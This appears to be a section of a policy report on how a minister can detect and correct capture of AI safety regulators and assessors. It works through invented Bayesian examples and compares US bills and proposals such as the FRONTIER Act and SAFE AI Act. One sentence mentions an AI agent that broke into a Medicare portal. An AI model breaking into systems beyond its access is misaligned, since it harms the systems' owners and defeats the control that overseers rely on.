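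## How to judge the evidence and correct a captured regulator

Suppose the regulator admits that it dropped the tests a week after a developer asked it to. That alone does not prove capture or justify dismissing anyone, because the developer might have pointed out that the tests no longer worked, in which case the regulator was right to listen.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss give three conditions for a sound diagnosis. Somebody who alleges capture should:

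1. Give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn.
2. Show that policy shifted away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry deliberately sought the shift, and that its efforts were effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A minister can largely check these conditions without understanding the tests. In an invented example, a law requires an institute to test whether each advanced model can help with cyberattacks. That law provides the account of the public interest. The institute dropped three of its 100 planned tests last year and 16 of 100 this year, so it has moved away from the law's goal. To find out whether developers contributed to this change, a clerk sorts this year's tests by whether a developer had objected to them. Developers had objected to 20, and the institute dropped 12 of those (60%).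 It dropped only four of the other 80 (5%).

A budget cut would probably have affected both groups of tests, so the gap suggests that the objections influenced which tests were dropped. But the objections may have been justified if developers picked out the worst-designed tests. The minister should therefore ask independent specialists to judge all 16 dropped tests without telling them which ones developers disliked. If the specialists would have kept 10 of the 12 that drew objections, the case for capture is strong.

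A rule that benefits developers is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners "is virtually certain to succeed". Once large textile companies had complied with American limits on cotton dust in mills, they stopped asking for changes. Another economist, W. Kip Viscusi, presumed that they liked the rule because its cost kept out new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive through inertia, because American laws are hard to change, or because the public supports it. A developer that stops complaining about a safety law may likewise have got used to it.

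In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter adds that a regulator may have good reasons to weigh some features of a company more heavily than others. For example, it might grant a waiver more readily to a developer that has always reported its own faults.

A minister often can't wait for evidence of all three conditions, as a scholar can, because the developer may release the model next month. Weaker evidence can still justify a more modest response, as long as the minister has considered what else could explain the evidence.

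### Rival explanations

| Explanation | What the minister would expect to find | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Developers have captured the regulator | Its mistakes mostly favour developers and follow their requests | Compare decisions that developers had tried to influence with similar ones that they had not |
| The regulator honestly agrees with developers | It can show its reasoning, and specialists without ties to developers accept it | Have those specialists judge the decisions without knowing who asked for them |
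| The regulator lacks money or skill | It is late with most things, and some of its mistakes hurt developers | Lend it staff and see whether the work improves |
| Politicians gave it orders | Its conduct changed after an instruction, whether or not developers wanted the change | Ask for the instruction, and for the politicians' own meeting logs |
| Nobody has revisited an old rule | The rule stayed the same while AI models changed | Ask when the regulator last considered changing it |

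Honest agreement is the hardest of these to distinguish from capture, especially cultural capture, because the officials are sincere in both cases. One possible check is to remove the company names from two equally good explanations for a bad test result, one from a company the officials admire and one from a company they distrust. If the officials accept both, but had accepted only the admired company's when they knew the source, that company's status probably influenced them. To show capture, the minister would still need evidence that the company had cultivated this bias.

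Several explanations can be true at once. A regulator may be short of staff because developers lobbied the legislature to cut its budget. Its officials would then be blameless and the remedy would be more funding, but developers would still have weakened the regulation on purpose.

An order from a politician can have a similar origin. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. The administration's draft order for federal oversight of a standards body stalled the same month that news of the call came out. The timing alone doesn't show that the call had any effect, and other developers had asked for the oversight. An overseer who suspected a connection would have to apply Carpenter and Moss's conditions to the White House instead of the regulator.

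### Adding up the signs

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a sign points to capture. It is how many times more probable the sign is if the regulator is captured than if it is not. In this invented example, a minister starts with a 10% probability that a testing institute is captured, meaning that developers have improperly changed some of its important safety decisions. If capture were defined more broadly as some undue influence, the starting probability would be much higher than 10% if Moss and Carpenter are right that most regulatory systems are weakly captured.

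The minister then finds three signs:

| Sign | Chance of seeing it if captured | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers softened several findings without new evidence | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Testers reported cheap seeded faults but missed costly ones | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| The institute approved most waivers for the largest developer and few for others | 60% | 30% | 2 |

A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. If the signs are independent, the minister can multiply these odds by all three ratios:

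odds = (1/9) × 3 × 4 × 2 ≈ 2.67

probability = 2.67 / (1 + 2.67) ≈ 73%

The same calculation is easier to follow with 10,000 imaginary institutes. Of the 1,000 captured ones, 72 would show all three signs (1,000 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6), as would 27 of the 9,000 others. So 72 of the 99 institutes with all three signs would be captured.

Suppose the minister then learns that the institute lost most of its cybersecurity specialists in the spring. The remaining staff relied on developers' explanations when they edited findings. They missed the costly faults because most of those involved cyberattacks. They also approved the waiver requests with the most detailed technical arguments, and most of those requests came from the largest developer. One staff shortage could have produced all three signs.

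If shortages like this are common, perhaps 130 of the 9,000 honest institutes would show all three signs, instead of 27. The signs together are then worth a ratio of only about 5, and the probability of capture is about 36%:

72 / (72 + 130) ≈ 36%

The minister can test this explanation by lending the institute some cybersecurity specialists for three months, which also gives it help it needs. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the institute would keep favouring developers if it were captured, and a 20% chance if it were only short of staff. If the favouritism continues, the probability of capture rises from 36% to about 69%. If it stops, the probability falls to about 12%.

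The minister also has to count searches that found no sign of capture, because counting only the bad signs exaggerates the case for it. If the institute's meeting logs looked normal, and normal logs are half as likely from a captured institute as from an independent one, the original 73% probability of capture falls to 57%.

Nobody has measured these ratios for AI regulators, so the minister could ask several people to estimate them separately in writing, before anyone opens the records, and repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest figures. With ratios of 2, 2 and 1.5, the three independent signs would give 40% instead of 73%. The starting figure matters as much, since with the original ratios, starting at 3% would give 43% and starting at 30% would give 91%. The method is therefore most useful for showing which estimate the conclusion depends on and for preventing people from counting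 one cause three times.

### What each level of suspicion justifies

Suppose an action brings a net gain of G if the regulator is captured and a net loss of L if it is not. On average, the action is worthwhile when the probability of capture is greater than:

L / (L + G)

In a hypothetical case, having a second team repeat the most important tests would waste $1 million if the assessor were honest and bring a net gain of $20 million if it were captured. Repeating the tests is therefore worthwhile if the probability of capture is above about 5%. Replacing the assessor would also gain $20 million if it were captured, but would lose $30 million if it were honest, because a new assessor would need months to learn the work. Replacement is therefore worthwhile only above 60%. The minister should repeat the tests and keep the assessor if the probability is 36%, and replace the assessor if it is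 73%.

The levels below are rough, and the minister should lower them when a mistake could cost many lives.

| Probability of capture | Reasonable response | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Written questions, and the usual random back-checks | Public accusations |
| 10% to 30% | Order staff to keep emails and drafts; get a second opinion on a few decisions | Changing the regulator's powers |
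| 30% to 60% | Repeat important tests; require a second signature on waivers; temporarily move the managers concerned to other cases | Dismissals |
| Above 60% | Replace the assessor or give its work to another body; reopen past approvals | Punishing individuals without evidence against them personally |

Even at 73%, there is more than a one in four chance that the assessor is honest. A government can still choose another contractor on that evidence, because no company is entitled to a contract. It shouldn't end an official's career on the same evidence, which is about the organisation and might have nothing to do with that official.

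A government regulator is also harder to replace than a private assessor, because somebody has to enforce the law in the meantime. Carpenter wrote in ProMarket that capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a regulatory system. A minister who is fairly sure that a regulator is captured will usually do better to take away only the decisions that developers have influenced.

### What the corrections change and cost

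| Correction | What it changes | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period before an official can join a developer | The value of a future job as a reward | Fewer specialists apply | A developer hires the official through a consultancy |
| Government assigns assessors | The developer's power to choose a lenient one | Somebody has to keep a list, run a draw and settle objections | Too few assessors are qualified |
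| Pooled fees or a levy | The assessor's fear of losing a client | Developers pay for inspections that they don't control | Developers can stop paying or renegotiate |
| Licensing of assessors | The assessor's fear of losing the right to work | Paperwork, which may keep out new assessors | The government can't manage without the assessor |
| In-house expertise | The regulator's dependence on developers' information | Salaries and computing power | Politicians control what the staff may find or publish |
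| Outside review by an audit office | The chance that somebody finds a concealment | The time of auditors and regulators | Nobody acts on the review |

A narrow cooling-off period restricts staff less than a general one. In American banking, a senior examiner who has been in charge of examining a bank cannot work for that bank for a year after leaving the agency, but can work for most others. A similar rule in AI would let a tester leave for any developer except the one whose models she had just tested. Still, a specialist who spent even a year away from frontier models would fall behind. The government could pay people while they waited, but ten specialists on $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, a large share of CAISSI's budget. The federal restriction seems to have little effect on incentives even when doubled in length, so a minister should not expect much from this correction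 alone.

In the Gujarat experiment, government assignment, central payment and back-checks together cut false reports sharply. For AI, the central payment would have to come from developers or taxpayers. If developers pay, the terms will affect how much influence they have over the regulator. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund much of the government's review of new drugs. Congress must renew the fees every five years, after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) negotiates its performance targets with the industry. The fees let the agency hire more reviewers, but the negotiations give companies a regular chance to influence how it works. By contrast, after Enron's collapse, Congress funded the new board that inspects company auditors through a compulsory fee on public companies. A permanent levy under a formula set in law would give AI developers less to bargain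 over.

Licensing lets the government remove a bad assessor. Under the draft Great American AI Act of June, the government could revoke an assessor's licence for "material failures of independence" or for obsolete methods, according to the Office of Representative Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. But if only three organisations can test for biological risks, the government will hesitate to remove one of them, and the organisation will know it. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a temporary ban on new clients, would be more credible.

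The same draft would protect licensed assessors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Few organisations might be willing to assess a dangerous technology without that protection, but careless assessors would risk less, and victims could not use a lawsuit to find out what an assessor had missed. A compromise would protect only assessors that had run every test they planned and disclosed their ties to the developer.

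In-house experts reduce a regulator's dependence on developers more directly than any rule on conflicts of interest. Representative Trahan's office says in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) that the June draft would authorise $100 million a year for the government's testing centre, now CAISSI, and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The office puts the centre's current funding at $15 million, while ABC News reported $10 million. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year, including computing power, the extra $85 million would pay for about 210. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, because an authorisation only permits later spending.

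The small number of frontier developers makes government assessment more realistic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five such developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a market of private assessors, if the testing centre had the capacity. A government may need private auditors to inspect hundreds of factories, but it could plausibly test every major model from five developers itself.

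*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the version of the FRONTIER Act that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. That version would have Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), report every year on whether assessors remained independent of developers. By law, a president can't dismiss the GAO's head. The office could compare assessors' contracts, payments and later jobs without judging any tests, but it can't make the regulator follow its advice.

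Senator Sheldon Whitehouse proposed giving a similar task to inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments. Carpenter liked the idea because inspectors general have the investigative tools to trace industry influence, but worried in ProMarket that they were already too busy. A president can also remove them more easily, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. Carpenter doubted that other reviewers would do better. Courts are poorly suited to deciding when influence becomes capture, and a cost-benefit analysis can show that a rule is wasteful without showing why. Universities depend on government and corporate money. Carpenter suggested an executive order with clear criteria, reasoning that officials tend to respond when somebody reviews their decisions against a stated test.

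### The designs now on offer

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on licensing. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), which describes the July version, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee independent verification organisations. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules for the verifiers and minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. Each developer would then hire a licensed verifier, so the verifier would still have a commercial reason to please its client.

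*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions created the office of the Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. One political appointee would therefore write the rules for verifiers on conflicts of interest, funding disclosure and loss of a licence, and decide which verifiers had broken them.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the November version. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as the least prescriptive of the three main bills, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. This weakens regulation and also makes capture harder to detect, because an overseer has no legal definition of "safe enough" to use in showing that a verifier has drifted towards the industry.

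The SAFE AI Act would have government do more of the work itself. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November. At the release, Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself" and promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Maloy, the only Republican of the three, emphasised an outside check on developers' work and room for states to set their own safeguards. A discussion draft followed within about two weeks.

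Under that draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the government would set standards that models would have to meet. Government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use would cover models like the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, which pre-release tests miss. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Lawsuits could then bring out evidence that a captured regulator had ignored.

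The draft is vulnerable to capture in two ways. Evaluators stationed inside a company may adopt its outlook, so the government would need to rotate them and back-check their results. The bill would also let CAISSI limit how fast a company's models improve. That decision would be worth billions of dollars to a developer, giving it a much stronger reason to influence the people who make it.

The Commerce Secretary's power to halt models would begin almost at once, while the rest of the bill would take effect after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary might have to decide which models to stop without the evaluators and standards that the law was supposed to provide. Developers and the White House would have plenty of opportunity to press their views on the Secretary.

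The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse would sit between developers and private auditors. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry and assign each audit to an auditor. A developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with repeat business, and new auditors could get work without first winning over a large client. The main weakness is that the fee would be opt-in, so a large contributor could threaten to leave whenever it disliked a report. A legal duty to take part, or a rule that denied government contracts to companies that stayed out, would weaken that threat.

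The Council on Foreign Relations' article proposes separating three jobs from the start: defining "safe" and "tested", building the testing equipment, and carrying out the evaluations. Developers could fund the equipment, but not the definitions, through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which already runs common AI benchmarks. An evaluator that wanted to please a developer could not then lower the pass mark. An overseer could also locate a failure more easily, because a weak standard and a lenient test would come from different organisations.

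Separating those who define "safe" from those who test for it doesn't remove the industry's influence over the testing tools. If developers paid for tools that measured hacking well and deception badly, evaluators would detect hacking more reliably than deception, even with a good standard. Whoever defines "safe" should therefore also list the abilities that the tools must be able to measure, and an independent team should test the tools on models with known faults.

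A government could combine these designs by setting the standard with public money, assigning private auditors through a clearinghouse, keeping its own testers for the most dangerous abilities and having an audit office review all of them. That would cost more than any one design, and the organisations would compete for the few specialists available. If a government can afford only part of this, it should probably start by taking the choice of assessor away from developers and having somebody back-check the results, since the evidence for those measures is strongest.

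### Two opposite mistakes

A minister who responds to capture by banning the regulator from hiring anyone who has worked for a developer could make it more dependent on developers for information. Suppose the regulator needs 20 testers, and 30 of its 40 qualified applicants have worked for a developer in the past four years. A ban would leave it with ten. Those ten would be less likely to share the industry's outlook, but they would have to ask developers about everything they didn't know.

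It would be better to keep people off particular cases. If the industry has six leading developers, a tester who used to work for one can still test models from the other five. She may judge her former employer's competitors too harshly, so the regulator could pair her with a colleague from a university or another government agency. Testers would also have to sell their shares in developers before they started. People with no recent ties to any developer could make the final decision on a release, since they would need judgement more than current technical skill.

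The opposite mistake is to protect a regulator from developers by putting it entirely under a politician's control. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can fire the heads of almost any federal agency. The Federation of American Scientists says *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision that ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, has also weakened expert agencies. Partly for this reason, it favors private auditors under government oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart instead want Congress to create a new expert agency with its own statute. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider regulation by presidential bargaining less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation by statute or ordinary rules.

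Political control can also make capture easier. A developer might fail to win over 50 testers and their managers, but if the president can overrule them all, it needs to persuade only one person. Secrecy adds to the danger. The Council on Foreign Relations' article warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would become a prime target for spies, and could turn into an arm of the intelligence agencies without their usual safeguards. Few outsiders could then tell whether it had treated a company leniently, or why.

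No regulator can be fully independent, because somebody has to appoint its leaders and pay its staff. But a government can prevent any single politician or company from controlling the appointments, the money, the tests and the publication of results. One inexpensive way to do this, included in the June draft, is to let state attorneys general choose to receive every audit report, so that findings would reach officials whom the White House does not appoint. Commercial secrets and instructions for attacks would need protection, but the states would still know that a warning existed.

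An audit office can also check for political influence by comparing how often the regulator dropped a test after a minister's office objected with how often it dropped other tests. For this to work, the regulator has to log calls from ministers as carefully as calls from developers, including calls from the minister who ordered the investigation.
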